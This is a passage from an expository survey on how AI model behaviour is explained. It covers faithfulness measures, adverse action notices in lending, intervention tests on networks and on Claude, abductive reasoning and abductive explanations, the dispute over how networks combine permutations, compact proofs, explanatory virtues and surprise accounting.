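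- **What counts as agreement.** A good rationale keeps the score up when it is alone (sufficiency) or brings the score down when it is missing (comprehensiveness). For infidelity, the attribution has to predict the size of each change.
- **Aggregation.** Most measures average the results over all the comparisons. One uses a correlation instead, so the attribution's numbers have to rise and fall with the changes in score but need not equal them.

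Shanklin and colleagues rewrote eight published measures in this form. They also built a model with four features and three attributions for its output. One attribution ranks first on infidelity, another on sufficiency and the third on comprehensiveness. The model behaves normally, since adding a feature never lowers its score.

Imprecision doesn't explain why the measures disagree, because every number for the lending model is already exact. Shanklin and colleagues conclude that "faithful" is an incomplete requirement, which people have to complete for each use. Jacovi and Goldberg similarly proposed in *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) that an explanation should be faithful to the chain of causes that people read into it. Sun (2026), in *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, also suggests that no single measure is enough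 for every task.

Shanklin and colleagues convincingly explain why sufficiency and comprehensiveness conflict, but they consider only measures that use a fixed model's scores. Someone who requires an explanation to match the model's internal steps disagrees with them about what accuracy is, not just about the details. They acknowledge that this dispute is possible, but their framework cannot resolve it.

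### Reasons for refusing credit in the United States

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act requires an American lender that refuses someone credit to send an *adverse action notice* giving the "principal reasons". Under the official interpretation of the Act's regulations, these reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored", and the lender may not leave out any principal reason. Shanklin and colleagues read this as a legal requirement of faithfulness. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which oversees the rules, stated in 2022 that the requirement applies in full to complex algorithms. It withdrew that statement in 2025 along with much other guidance, and it changed other parts of the regulations in 2026, but lenders must still give accurate reasons.

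The rules don't prescribe a method for choosing the reasons. Researchers at the bank Wells Fargo proposed one based on Shapley values, and the bank later applied for a patent on it. The method groups related inputs into factors that a customer could understand, such as credit history. It then divides the difference between the applicant and an approved reference applicant among those factors, and the notice lists the factors with the largest shares. Shanklin and colleagues examined whether the purpose of the notices justifies this method.

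They found good grounds for using a reference applicant who only just qualifies. The notice has to explain why the lender refused the applicant instead of approving them, and it should show where the refused applicant fell short. One of the official examples also compares applicants with people at or slightly above the passing score. The bank's method allows such a reference, although the researchers' own illustration used a much stronger applicant.

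The choice of reference greatly changes the explanation of the lending model's output. The approved applicant closest to the 0.5 threshold has a low income but no missed payment or short address history, and scores 0.4. With that person as the reference, the Shapley values are 0.3 for the short address history, 0.2 for the missed payment and zero for the low income, which both applicants have. The short address history is now the main reason, although it had by far the smallest share before.

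Shanklin and colleagues could not settle how to treat factors that work together. In their example, a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit raise an applicant's risk score by 4, but only in combination. Late payments independently raise it by 3, and recent credit inquiries by 2.5. The Shapley method splits the 4 equally, giving the first two factors 2 each, so a notice with room for two reasons lists the late payments and the inquiries. Yet correcting either of the first two factors would lower the score by 4, more than correcting either listed factor. If the record of credit use were wrong, the notice would give the applicant no reason to check it.

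Ranking factors by what would happen if each one changed alone does not always work. Suppose a penalty applies when *either* of two factors is bad, and an applicant has both. Changing one leaves the penalty in place, so the ranking would attribute the penalty to neither factor. The loan applicant similarly has two separate grounds for refusal. The most accurate notice would state both, but the rules don't require a lender to describe how a factor counted against someone.

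### Intervening on the model

Researchers can also change the model instead of the input. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) did this in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* to test methods that highlight the parts of an image that matter to a network. They replaced the network's trained parameters with random numbers, layer by layer, until all the layers were random. The highlighting from plain gradients changed, but the highlighting from a method called Guided BackProp barely did. It looked much like the output of an edge detector, which traces the outlines in a picture without using a trained model.

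This check was influential, and researchers still use it, as in *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025). But *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) showed that the results depend on the images. Guided BackProp also passed in specially designed tasks where each image held several objects and only one determined the right answer. Moreover, passing shows only that an explanation depends on the model's parameters, not that it describes them correctly.

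An intervention is a stronger test when the explanation predicts a particular result. Lindsey and colleagues gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the sentence "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", and it answered "Austin". The model could have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then found the capital of Texas, or it could have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin. The graph of its features suggested that it did both. One path ran from features for Dallas to features for Texas and then to "Austin", and another ran more directly from Dallas to "Austin".

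The researchers tested the path through Texas in the original model. When they suppressed the Dallas features, the Texas features weakened and the model named other state capitals. They then found the California features by running the same sentence with Oakland in place of Dallas. When they ran the Dallas sentence again with the Texas features suppressed and the California features activated, the model answered "Sacramento", the capital of California. A memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not account for that answer.

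The test has a limit, which Šekrst and Geld (2026) discuss in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*. The Texas and California features belong to the replacement model, not to the original. In *Circuit Tracing*, Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) built such replacements. For a smaller language model, their best one predicted the same next word as the original on half of a set of test texts, after they excluded the easiest words. When they study a single text, they add corrections that make the outputs match exactly. Even then, they warn, the two models may use different mechanisms, as the two lending programs do.

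Šekrst and Geld consider the problem reduced but not removed. The features come from the replacement, but the original model answered "Sacramento". A replacement that badly misrepresented the original would tend to make predictions that failed. Lindsey and colleagues also rely most on the model's final answers, because their way of intervening guarantees some of the agreement between the graph and the network's activations, so that agreement is not independent evidence. The experiment gives good reason to believe that Claude has a route to the answer through something that represents Texas, but it doesn't show how much of the original "Austin" came from that route and how much from the shortcut.

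## How does one reason from what a model does to an explanation of it?

Researchers have to think of an explanation before they can test it. Lindsey and colleagues could replace Claude's internal representation of Texas with one of California only because they already suspected that Claude used the Texas representation to reach its answer. *Abduction* is the philosophical term for reasoning from an observation to a hypothesis that would explain it.

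### From suspecting to accepting

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce coined the term. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Peirce on Abduction* gives his schema, which runs roughly as follows:

1. Someone observes a surprising fact, C.
2. If A were true, C would be "a matter of course".
3. So there is reason to suspect that A is true.

Suppose the loan applicant's missed payment turns out to be a clerical error. The lender deletes it and runs the application again, and the model still refuses the loan. This would surprise anyone who thought the missed payment was the whole reason. If the model refused everyone with a low income, the second refusal would be expected, so there is reason to suspect that it does. The suspicion is reasonable but wrong, because a low income alone scores only 0.4.

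Peirce thought that abduction was the only kind of reasoning that introduces new ideas. Harry Frankfurt objected in 1958 that the hypothesis, A, already appears in the second step, so someone must have thought of it before the inference starts. He also rejected the reading that the schema describes how people choose which hypotheses to test, because infinitely many hypotheses may account for the same fact. According to the encyclopedia, however, a hypothesis can entail a fact without explaining it, so there may be only a few satisfactory explanations to choose from.

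Most philosophers now use "abduction" for a stronger inference, which Gilbert Harman named *inference to the best explanation* in 1965. One concludes that a hypothesis is true because it would explain the evidence better than any other. Harman adds, in the passage quoted in *Inferring and Explaining*, that one must first be able to reject all the alternatives. *Harman and Inference to the Best Explanation* raises the possibility that nobody can do this in typical cases.

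Peirce's schema is for proposing a hypothesis, while Harman's inference is for accepting one, and evidence good enough to propose a hypothesis may be far too weak to accept it. After the second refusal, the hypothesis that a low income is enough is worth testing, but so is the hypothesis that the lender's correction never reached the model.

### The likeliest explanation and the loveliest

In *Inference to the Best Explanation*, Lipton (2000) distinguishes two senses of "best". The *likeliest* explanation is the most probable, while the *loveliest* would provide the most understanding if it were correct. The explanation that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormative power" is very likely to be true but provides almost no understanding. The same is true of a lender's explanation that a model refused an application because it met the model's conditions for refusal.

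Lipton argues that "infer the likeliest explanation" is almost empty advice, like telling a cook that great chefs prepare the tastiest meals. The interesting claim is that scientists use an explanation's "loveliness", meaning virtues such as simplicity and precision, as a guide to how likely it is. Critics can reply that scientists are guided by something else, such as probability theory, which already implies that a precise prediction gives a hypothesis more support when it comes true.

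Even if scientists do reason this way, it is unclear why doing so should lead them to the truth. Lipton asks, "Why should we suppose that ours is the loveliest of all possible worlds?" The worry seems especially serious for learned models, because training rewards correct outputs, not tidy methods. For example, the lovelier account of how Claude added 36 and 59 is that it carried the 1, but the evidence favours the account that it combined a rough estimate with a memorised last digit.

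Woods, Ryan and Alexander (2026) apply the same two terms to explanations of AI in *Causal Explanations from the Geometric Properties of ReLU Neural Networks*. However, their formula for likeliness, P(X|E), gives the probability of the event X if the explanation E holds, not the probability that E is true. For example, "the model refuses everyone" would make it certain that the model refuses the applicant, but that explanation is false.

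### An investigation in stages

Hoffman, Clancey and Mueller (2020) argue in *Explaining AI as an Exploratory Process* that Peirce saw abduction as an exploration that takes time, though his schema makes it look like a single step. They find five stages in his writings: noticing something surprising, generating possible explanations, judging how plausible they are, settling on one, and extending it to new cases, which may overturn it.

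An investigator can't see the lending model's table but can submit made-up applications and read the scores. The investigator is surprised that the model still refuses the applicant even without the missed payment, and thinks of three explanations: the correction never reached the model, a low income is enough for a refusal, or a short address history is enough. Low income seems the most plausible, since lenders usually care about income.

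Each explanation makes a prediction. If the correction never reached the model, the score should still be 0.9, but it has dropped to 0.8. The other two explanations are also wrong, because the model grants a loan to an applicant whose only weakness is a low income and to one whose only weakness is a short address history.

The investigator now has to revise the hypothesis. Perhaps any two of the three facts are enough for a refusal, or perhaps it takes both a low income and a short address history. These hypotheses give different predictions for someone with a missed payment and a low income, and the model refuses that person. The first hypothesis is simple and fits every result so far, so the investigator settles on it.

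Then the investigator applies the rule to a new case, an applicant with only a missed payment. The rule predicts a loan, but the model refuses. The investigator next hypothesizes that the model refuses anyone who has missed a payment or has both a low income and a short address history. This hypothesis fits all the results and correctly predicts the two remaining rows of the table.

| Facts submitted | Result | Hypothesis ruled out |
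| --- | --- | --- |
| L and A | 0.8, refusal | The correction never reached the model |
| L | 0.4, loan granted | A low income is enough |
| A | 0.1, loan granted | A short address history is enough |
| M and L | 0.7, refusal | Only L and A together are enough |
| M | 0.6, refusal | It takes two facts |

Real investigations can follow the same pattern. Lipton's example is Ignaz Semmelweis, a nineteenth-century doctor who studied childbed fever, an often fatal disease of women who had just given birth. Semmelweis considered epidemics, overcrowding, poor diet and rough treatment, but these did not explain why nearly all the cases were in one of the hospital's two maternity wards. Medical students who came straight from autopsies examined women only in that ward. Semmelweis suspected that the students were infecting the women, so he had them disinfect their hands. Fewer women there then caught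 the fever, which supported his hypothesis.

Hoffman and colleagues conclude that "being an explanation" is a property of an activity rather than a statement. They want explanation tools to let people explore where a system works well and where it fails, instead of giving them finished explanations. This is sensible advice about finding explanations, although they support it with theory rather than an experiment. But if an investigator arrives at a rule by exploring a model, the rule would be just as true of the model if a colleague had guessed it.

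### The best of a bad lot

All three of the investigator's first hypotheses were false, so choosing the best of them would have been a mistake. Van Fraassen made this objection to inference to the best explanation in 1989, calling such a choice "the best of a bad lot". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Abduction* (2011) explains that the inference is reliable only if the candidates people consider usually include the best possible explanation. There is little reason to expect this, since people hardly ever consider every potential explanation. *A Defence of van Fraassen's Critique of Abductive Inference* (Ladyman, Douven and colleagues, including van Fraassen, 1997) adds that the problem would remain even if the best of all possible explanations were always true.

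One reply is Lipton's fuller statement of the rule, which is to infer the best of the available competing explanations "when the best one is sufficiently good". This would let the investigator reject all three of the first hypotheses. It helps less with the hypothesis "any two facts", which looked good after several tests but was false.

Another reply, proposed by the philosopher Theo Kuipers, is to infer only that the best candidate is closer to the truth than its rivals. That conclusion holds here, since "any two facts" is right about seven of the table's eight rows, while "only L and A together" is right about five.

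Stathis Psillos, whom Ladyman and colleagues were answering, argued that scientists' background knowledge narrows the hypotheses to those worth considering. But this knowledge can mislead, as it did when the investigator's knowledge of lenders pointed to income. In *There Are No Bad Lots*, Davey argues that the objection refutes only badly formulated versions of the inference, and offers a version that withstands it.

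For a small enough model, one can avoid the problem by listing every hypothesis about its behaviour. If a model accepts or refuses applications based on three yes-or-no facts, there are eight possible applications and 2⁸ = 256 possible rules. The true rule must be on the list, and testing all eight applications is enough to find it. But with *n* facts there are 2 to the power of 2ⁿ rules, which is far too many to list for thirty facts. Such a list also doesn't cover hypotheses about a model's internal workings. In both cases, van Fraassen's objection is a good reason to treat even a well-tested explanation as provisional.

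### Abduction in logic

Computer scientists have a more exact definition of abduction, which Tudor, Zeng and colleagues (2025) give in *Building Trustworthy AI by Addressing its 16+2 Desiderata with Goal-Directed Commonsense Reasoning*. Let *T* be a theory, *O* an observation, and *A* a set of assumptions that one is allowed to make. A set *E* of assumptions from *A* explains *O* if:

- *T* and *E* together entail *O*, and
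- *T* and *E* are consistent with each other.

For example, suppose the theory includes the rule that either rain or the sprinkler makes the lawn wet. "It rained" and "the sprinkler was on" then each explain a wet lawn. If the theory also includes the fact that it did not rain, the second condition excludes "it rained". Without that condition, any contradiction would explain everything, because a contradiction entails every statement.

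*Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (Ignatiev, Narodytska and Marques-Silva, 2018) applies this definition to classifiers, models that sort inputs into classes. The theory is a logical description of the model, the observation is its output, and the permitted assumptions are the facts in the input. An *abductive explanation* is a minimal set of those facts that guarantees the output, whatever the other facts might be. "Minimal" means that removing any fact from the set breaks the guarantee.

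To find such a set, a program starts with all the facts and tries leaving out each one in turn. If the remaining facts still guarantee the output, the program drops that fact. Suppose it tries the missed payment first. With a low income and a short address history, the score is 0.8 or 0.9, so the model refuses either way and the program drops the missed payment. It can't then drop either of the other facts, so the result is {L, A}. If the program instead tries the low income first and then the short address history, it can drop both, and the result is {M}.

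These are the only two abductive explanations of this refusal. *Bound Propagation meets Constraint Simplification* (2026) notes that an output can have several, each highlighting different aspects of the input. Both are provably correct, so we can't choose between them by proof. A lender could prefer {M} because it is smaller and therefore easier to read, but it is no truer than the other. Finding the smallest set can also be much harder, since the number of checks may grow exponentially with the number of facts.

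The lender may not have to choose between the two grounds for refusal. Harman observes in *Competition for Evidential Support* that hypotheses can compete without contradicting each other, and says that when they do so is an unsolved problem. Here both grounds hold, so they compete only if the lender's letter can give just one.

Despite the name, an abductive explanation involves little of what Peirce described. Someone who sees a wet lawn has to guess that it rained, whereas the lender already knows all the applicant's facts. Ignatiev and colleagues point out that these facts are bound to be consistent with the model, so the lender only has to check whether a subset of them entails the output, which is deduction. The method resembles abduction only in working from the output back to facts that would produce it. It also avoids the bad-lot objection, because every candidate explanation is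 a subset of facts that the lender already has.

### What the guaranteed sets leave out

A reader needs both sets to see that the applicant can get a loan only by removing the missed payment and at least one of the other two facts, which breaks both guarantees.

The guarantee also covers only the class. {M} ensures a refusal, but the score could be anything from 0.6 to 0.9. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) extends the method to a model's confidence in its output. A set also does not show how each of its facts contributed. *Probabilistic Linear Explanations* (Koriche, Lagniez and Tran, 2026) gives the example of a borrower with an interest rate of 8 per cent. A low debt ratio contributed −3 points and a short credit history contributed +11, but a list of the two would not show that they had opposite effects.

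Many sets of facts that guarantee an output are too long to be useful. Koriche and colleagues imagine an applicant whose approval is guaranteed only by six conditions together, including income, citizenship and time in employment. They suggest accepting a shorter set that nearly guarantees the output. In their example, 98 per cent of applicants who match on income and debt ratio are also approved. The lending model refuses applicants with low income in three of the four combinations of the other facts. If those combinations were equally common, "low income" would count as a near-guarantee of refusal, with an error of 25 per cent.

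A list of pixels means little to a person, so *Concept-Based Abductive and Contrastive Explanations for Behaviors of Vision Models* (2026) builds the sets from concepts that people can name.

### What a guarantee costs

Checking one set of facts on the lending model takes at most eight look-ups, but for a neural network, the program has to prove that no permitted change to the other inputs would alter the output. *Explaining, Fast and Slow* (2025) notes that such problems are NP-complete, so no known method solves all of them quickly. Even if the program can safely leave out each of several facts alone, it may not be able to leave them all out together. The applicant could lose any one of the three facts and still be refused, but not all three.

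In *FAME*, Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues (2026) tested a faster method of the same name on a small network that recognises ten kinds of traffic sign. The leading earlier method took 185 seconds per image on average and produced sets of 338 features. FAME produced sets of 322 in about 7 seconds, but did not prove that they were minimal.

They also tried a somewhat deeper network that classifies photographs of 32 by 32 pixels. Exact methods consistently ran out of time or memory. FAME's main search took about 32 minutes per photograph on a powerful graphics processor and excluded an average of 476 of the 1,024 pixels, leaving more than half of the picture in the explanation. The guarantee holds only if each colour value in the excluded pixels changes by no more than 2 steps on a scale of 255. This network is tiny compared with a modern language model.

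An exact account of a whole network is even less practical. Woods and colleagues study networks that divide their inputs into regions and apply one simple formula in each. A network with *n* units could have up to 2ⁿ regions, though most have far fewer. To explain one output, Woods and colleagues search outwards from the input's region until they reach a region with the alternative output.

### Must an explanation tool reason abductively?

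Medianovskyi and Pietarinen (2022), in *On Explainable AI and Abductive Inference*, argue that machine learning relies on induction, generalising from many examples, and that the explanation tools built on it produce only lists of influences. They regard these lists as "invitations for further investigation", which a person still has to turn into an explanation. They think a tool that answered "why" questions would itself have to reason by abduction. They use the term in Peirce's sense, the creative proposing of hypotheses, and reject equating it with inference to the best explanation.

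Medianovskyi and Pietarinen are largely right about the lists, because a list of numbers makes no definite claim, as Shanklin and colleagues point out. But that doesn't mean a better tool must reason abductively. Ignatiev and colleagues' method deduces a definite and true claim, "the missed payment was enough". Medianovskyi and Pietarinen themselves accept that a set of counterfactuals can sometimes satisfy a user without any abductive step.

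Their argument is stronger for models that are too large for such proofs, where someone has to propose hypotheses. A language model could propose them, but researchers disagree about whether that would be abduction. Floridi, Morley and colleagues (2025), in *What Kind of Reasoning (if any) is an LLM actually doing?*, distinguish weak abduction, generating a plausible hypothesis, from strong abduction, choosing the best one. They report that language models seem to do both, and often come close to human performance when choosing which of two options best explains a story. Yet they conclude that the models are continuing text according to learned probabilities, not reasoning abductively, and that the results look like abduction because the training data is full of people's explanations. Tudor and colleagues are also sceptical, citing studies that found language models' abductive skills somewhat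 lacking.

Floridi and colleagues offer a philosophical argument, not an experiment, and they don't sufficiently justify inferring how a model reasons from how it produces text. Claude learned arithmetic by predicting text, but researchers had to look inside it to find out how it adds. They would likewise have to examine a language model's mechanism to find out whether it compares hypotheses internally.

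Their other criticism is that a language model generates hypotheses without checking them against reality. They make an exception for models connected to other systems, which matters a great deal now that language models routinely use tools. A language model that could submit applications to the lending model and read the scores could run the investigator's tests. It might first propose "any two facts", as the investigator did, and the application with only a missed payment would refute that hypothesis too.

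## When several explanations fit, which should be preferred?

One extra application refuted the "any two facts" hypothesis about the lending model, but it can be much harder to decide between rival explanations of a neural network. In 2023, two teams studied the same kind of small network doing the same task and published incompatible accounts of how it worked.

### Two mechanisms for one task

There are 120 ways to shuffle five cards, and doing one shuffle after another always has the same effect as some single shuffle. The network receives two shuffles and has to output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing both in order.

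Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023), in *A Toy Model of Universality*, proposed that the network multiplies matrices, which are grids of numbers. A *representation* assigns a matrix to each shuffle so that multiplying the matrices of two shuffles gives the matrix of their combination. On this account, the network takes three steps:

1. It looks up the matrices for the two shuffles, *a* and *b*.
2. It multiplies them, which gives the matrix for the combined shuffle, *ab*.
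3. For each possible answer *c*, it multiplies that result by the matrix of the shuffle that undoes *c*, and adds up the numbers on the diagonal. The sum is largest for the right answer, because undoing the right answer puts every card back where it started.

Two of these diagonal sums, from two different representations, accounted for 84.8 per cent of the variation in the network's output scores. When Chughtai and colleagues replaced the scores with a combination of the two sums, the network's error on test examples fell by 70 per cent. They also reported finding the matrices inside the network.

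Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated this set-up in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets* and reached a different conclusion. They found that the network sorts shuffles into sets called *cosets*, such as the 24 shuffles that move the first card to fifth place. Two shuffles combined do this when one shuffle moves the first card to some place and the next moves the card in that place to fifth. A unit in the network that detects this gives each place a number (4, 2, 0, −2 or −4) for one shuffle and the opposite number for the other, so the two numbers add up to zero exactly when the places match. There are 25 combinations of a card and a place, and units like this one can together identify the answer.

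Stander and colleagues tested their coset account by intervention. Reversing the sign of one shuffle's numbers cut accuracy from almost 100 per cent to zero, but reversing both changed nothing, since the numbers still cancelled out. They found no sign of matrix multiplication except in the simplest representation, which records only whether a shuffle is odd or even. They argued that most of the evidence for the matrix account fitted the coset account equally well.

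Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, concluded that both teams had described the individual units correctly but had not worked out how the units combine. They noticed that the matrices move a small set of points among themselves, much as turning a tetrahedron swaps its corners. Each unit responds to where one of these points lands, so its response comes from a representation, as Chughtai and colleagues had observed. The response is also the same for every shuffle that sends the point to the same place, and those shuffles form a coset, as Stander and colleagues had observed. Wu and colleagues prove that a unit has both properties if and only if it responds in this way.

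Their account also explains why networks learn one four-by-four representation much more often than another of the same size. A complete mechanism needs a unit for every pair of points. The common representation can work with 5 points, and therefore 25 units, while the rare one needs at least 10 points, and therefore at least 100 units.

The more recent *Neural Networks Provably Learn Spectral Representations for Group Composition* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) proves that each unit in a similar network ends up with a single representation. The proof covers units that square their input, but the disputed networks did not use such units.

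### Turning an explanation into a proof

An elegant reconciliation can still be wrong about the networks, so Wu and colleagues tested theirs with *compact proofs*. *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) introduced this method. Anyone can prove how accurate a small network is by running it on every possible input. Someone who understands how the network works should be able to prove nearly as much about its accuracy with less computation.

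Gross and colleagues trained 151 networks to pick the largest of four whole numbers between 0 and 63. They found that the networks attend far more to larger numbers and copy the number they attend to most. They then wrote proofs that relied on this explanation to different degrees. Each proof guarantees a minimum accuracy. The figures below are averages over the networks.

| Proof | Approximate number of calculations | Guaranteed accuracy |
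| --- | --- | --- |
| Try every input | 140 trillion | 99.92% |
| Treat the network's main pathways separately | 34 million | 95.3% |
| Use more of the explanation | 2 million | 70.2% |

An explanation is better if it allows a shorter proof of the same guarantee, or a stronger guarantee from a proof of the same length. This standard doesn't rank the three proofs in the table, because the shorter ones give weaker guarantees.

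To prove that a shuffle network gives right answers, Wu and colleagues first build an idealised network that follows their explanation exactly. They calculate the right answer's lead over the highest-scoring wrong answer in this idealised network, which is so symmetrical that checking one pair of shuffles covers all 14,400. Then they calculate the most that the real network's scores could differ from the idealised ones. If the lead is larger than this difference, the real network must also give the right answer.

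They tried this on 100 networks. The proofs took about a third of the time needed to try every input, and for 45 of the networks they guaranteed an accuracy of at least 95 per cent. Proofs based on the coset account never guaranteed an accuracy above zero. The matrix account did not yield a useful proof either, because it does not specify how the units carry out the multiplication.

The new explanation also gave no guarantee for about half the networks. Wu and colleagues inspected these networks and found that many didn't actually work as the explanation described. Some lacked units for certain pairs of points.

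However, a weak guarantee is not strong evidence against an explanation. A proof has to assume the worst case for everything it leaves unexplained, and Wu and colleagues acknowledge that their own coset proofs may have been too pessimistic. Interventions, by contrast, can make a false explanation look right. When Wu and colleagues repeated Stander's interventions on a network for which the coset account could not be true, the results still supported it. Failing an intervention test counts heavily against an explanation, but passing one may count for little, and a strong guarantee is much better evidence in the explanation's favour.

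Compact proofs have not yet worked on large models. A proof has to assume the worst about the small unexplained errors in each part of a network, and these add up until it soon guarantees nothing. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) describes how to generate such proofs automatically from a crosscoder, a tool that breaks the activations of many layers into shared features. The paper obtained meaningful bounds for single layers of a small language model that writes children's stories, but not for the whole model.

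### The explanatory virtues

Philosophers have long proposed more general standards. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025), in *Evaluating Explanations*, begin with the conflict over the shuffle networks and argue that researchers need agreed criteria for choosing between explanations. They collect these criteria from several philosophical traditions and call them *explanatory virtues*, meaning properties that make an explanation more likely to be true. They give most of them a formula, in which *E* is the explanation and *x* is the data:

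accuracy = P(*x*|*E*), the probability of the data if the explanation is true

precision = the average of log P(*x*|*E*) over the data one would expect if *E* were true

co-explanation = log [P(*x*|*E*) ÷ (P(*x*₁|*E*) × P(*x*₂|*E*) × …)]

unification = the average co-explanation over the data one would expect if *E* were true

Accuracy depends on what actually happened, but precision depends only on how narrow the explanation's predictions are, so a false explanation can be very precise. Co-explanation compares the joint probability of all the data to the probability one gets by treating each item separately. It is high when the explanation connects the items.

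Suppose a lender refuses two applicants who have both missed a payment. One hypothesis is that the lender tosses a coin for each applicant. Another is that it tossed a single coin years ago to decide whether its model would refuse everyone with a missed payment or none of them. Using logarithms to base 2, which give answers in bits, the virtues are:

| Hypothesis | Accuracy | Precision | Co-explanation | Unification |
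| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A coin for each applicant | ¼ | −2 | 0 | 0 |
| One coin for everyone | ½ | −1 | 1 | 1 |
| The model refuses everyone with a missed payment | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The single coin is better than separate coins on all four measures, because it explains why the two results match. The explanation in the bottom row, which is true of the lending model, has the highest possible accuracy and precision. Yet its co-explanation is no better than that of separate coins, because when an explanation makes each result certain, considering the results together can't make them more probable. The formula therefore doesn't fully capture the idea that a good explanation connects many facts.

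*Simplicity* has three versions. *Parsimony* is the number of things the explanation mentions, *conciseness* is the number of bits needed to write it down, and *complexity* is the length of the shortest program that would produce it. A million digits of π take many bits to write down but have low complexity, because a short program can calculate them.

*Fruitfulness* has the same formula as accuracy, but is calculated on data that wasn't available when the explanation was proposed. For example, Einstein's theory of gravity predicted how much the sun would bend starlight before astronomers measured the bending in 1919.

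The shuffle networks memorise their training examples quickly but take much longer to learn to combine pairs of shuffles they have not seen. In *Grokking as a Subspace Search*, Jeong, Kim and Hwang (2026) used representation theory to calculate, before training, which part of the space of possible inputs a network would come to rely on. They found two candidates, each with 16 of the 120 dimensions. When they confined networks to such a part from the start, the median network learned the task in 150 training steps instead of 64,050. This supports the view that the networks rely on representations, but it doesn't show what the networks compute with them.

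An explanation is *falsifiable* if it makes predictions that could turn out to be wrong. It is also *hard to vary* if nobody can change its details without making it worse. Ayonrinde and Jaburi express this as a score:

log(accuracy) − complexity

An explanation is hard to vary if no small edit would raise its score. The physicist David Deutsch gives the example of a Greek myth in which winter comes because the goddess Demeter grieves while her daughter is in the underworld with Hades. The myth is falsifiable, since it implies that winter comes everywhere at once, and it is false, since Australia has summer during the northern winter. But any of its characters could be replaced without changing its predictions. The tilt of the Earth's axis explains why the hemispheres have opposite seasons, and no detail of that explanation can be changed without ruining it.

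Ayonrinde and Jaburi consider simplicity, fruitfulness and being hard to vary the most important virtues for deciding between explanations. An explanation must be falsifiable and describe a causal mechanism to be a candidate. A complete record of a network's calculations meets both conditions and is perfectly accurate, but it is a poor explanation because it simplifies nothing.

They also grade four current methods. Clustering, which sorts inputs or activations into groups, gives testable predictions but no mechanism. Sparse autoencoders describe activations as combinations of a few features from a large dictionary. These descriptions can be accurate, but they may be easy to vary, because researchers can keep enlarging the dictionary and some features hardly affect the output. Circuit studies provide mechanisms, but they usually treat each circuit in isolation and use few general laws. Compact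 proofs do best because they directly reward accuracy and simplicity.

These grades are the judgements of two researchers, and one of them, Jaburi, also worked on the compact proofs for the shuffle networks. The comparison is also uneven, because compact proofs are used to evaluate explanations that other methods have produced.

### Do the virtues point to the truth?

Ayonrinde and Jaburi define a virtue as a reliable indicator of truth. Whether simplicity meets that definition needs a separate argument, for which they refer readers to the philosopher Samuel Schindler. Accuracy and fruitfulness are straightforward to defend as virtues, since both measure how well an explanation fits the evidence. The case for simplicity is weaker because the simplest explanation can change depending on how simplicity is measured.

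Suppose one explanation of an activation names a single feature from a dictionary of a million, and another names two features from a dictionary of a hundred. The first is more parsimonious because it names fewer features, but the second is more concise because it takes only about 13 bits to specify, compared with about 20 for the first. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report that when researchers judged sparse autoencoders by conciseness instead of by the number of active features, they had a principled way to choose the dictionary size and avoided needlessly splitting features into narrower ones.

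Compact proofs add another measure, the time it takes to check the proof. The instruction "try every input" is very short but leads to the longest proof.

Even if everyone agreed on how to measure simplicity, an explanation's simplicity would be weak evidence that it is true of a particular model. All 100 of Wu's networks learned to combine shuffles almost perfectly, so anyone looking only at their answers could have given the same simple explanation for all of them, but it was false of nearly half. Wu and colleagues found that some of these exceptions had larger parameters and higher error than the networks the explanation described correctly, which suggests that training had got stuck on a worse solution.

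Unification did not settle the dispute over the shuffle networks either, because each side can claim to unify the same two sets of results. Chughtai and colleagues pointed out that their matrix account also covers networks that add numbers on a clock face, where 9 plus 5 is 2. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that approximate cosets explain both kinds of network.

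Ignoring simplicity would also be a mistake. Conspiracy theories often do well on co-explanation, since they connect many odd facts through one hidden cause. Ayonrinde and Jaburi, drawing on work by Wojtowicz and DeDeo, say these theories fail mainly because they need so many extra assumptions to deal with contrary evidence. Simplicity helps us decide which hypothesis to test first and reject additions that explain nothing new, but it isn't enough reason to believe a hypothesis is true of the model.

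### Adding up the surprise

If simplicity and accuracy both count, one needs to know how much of one is worth giving up for the other. The Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit research organisation, proposes measuring both in bits in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. An event with probability *p* has a surprise of log₂(1/*p*) bits, so a fair coin landing heads has a surprise of 1 bit. ARC adds two costs:

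total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise that remains given the explanation

The best explanation is the one with the lowest total surprise, which has two parts. The first is the number of things about the model that had to happen to be just right for the explanation to work. The second is how unlikely the behaviour would still be to someone who knew the explanation.

ARC's example is a circuit made of logic gates. An AND gate outputs TRUE if both its inputs are TRUE, an OR gate if at least one is, and a NOT gate reverses its input. The circuit's eight inputs feed into both an upper and a lower half. Each half has seven AND or OR gates, with NOT gates scattered among them, and a final gate combines the two halves. The circuit always outputs TRUE, although it looks random.

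Eight binary inputs can be set in 2⁸ = 256 ways. Without an explanation, TRUE and FALSE seem equally likely for each setting, so 256 TRUEs have a surprise of 256 bits.

**The final gate is an OR.** It could just as easily have been an AND, so specifying it takes 1 bit. An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three-quarters of the time. The remaining surprise is 256 × log₂(1/0.75), or about 106.25 bits, for a total of about 107.25 bits.

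**The NOT gates form a pattern.** Every connection in the upper half has a counterpart in the lower half. In each of the eight pairs nearest the inputs, exactly one connection has a NOT gate. In each of the other seven, either both have one or neither does. That makes 15 matches at 1 bit each, which brings the explanation to 16 bits.

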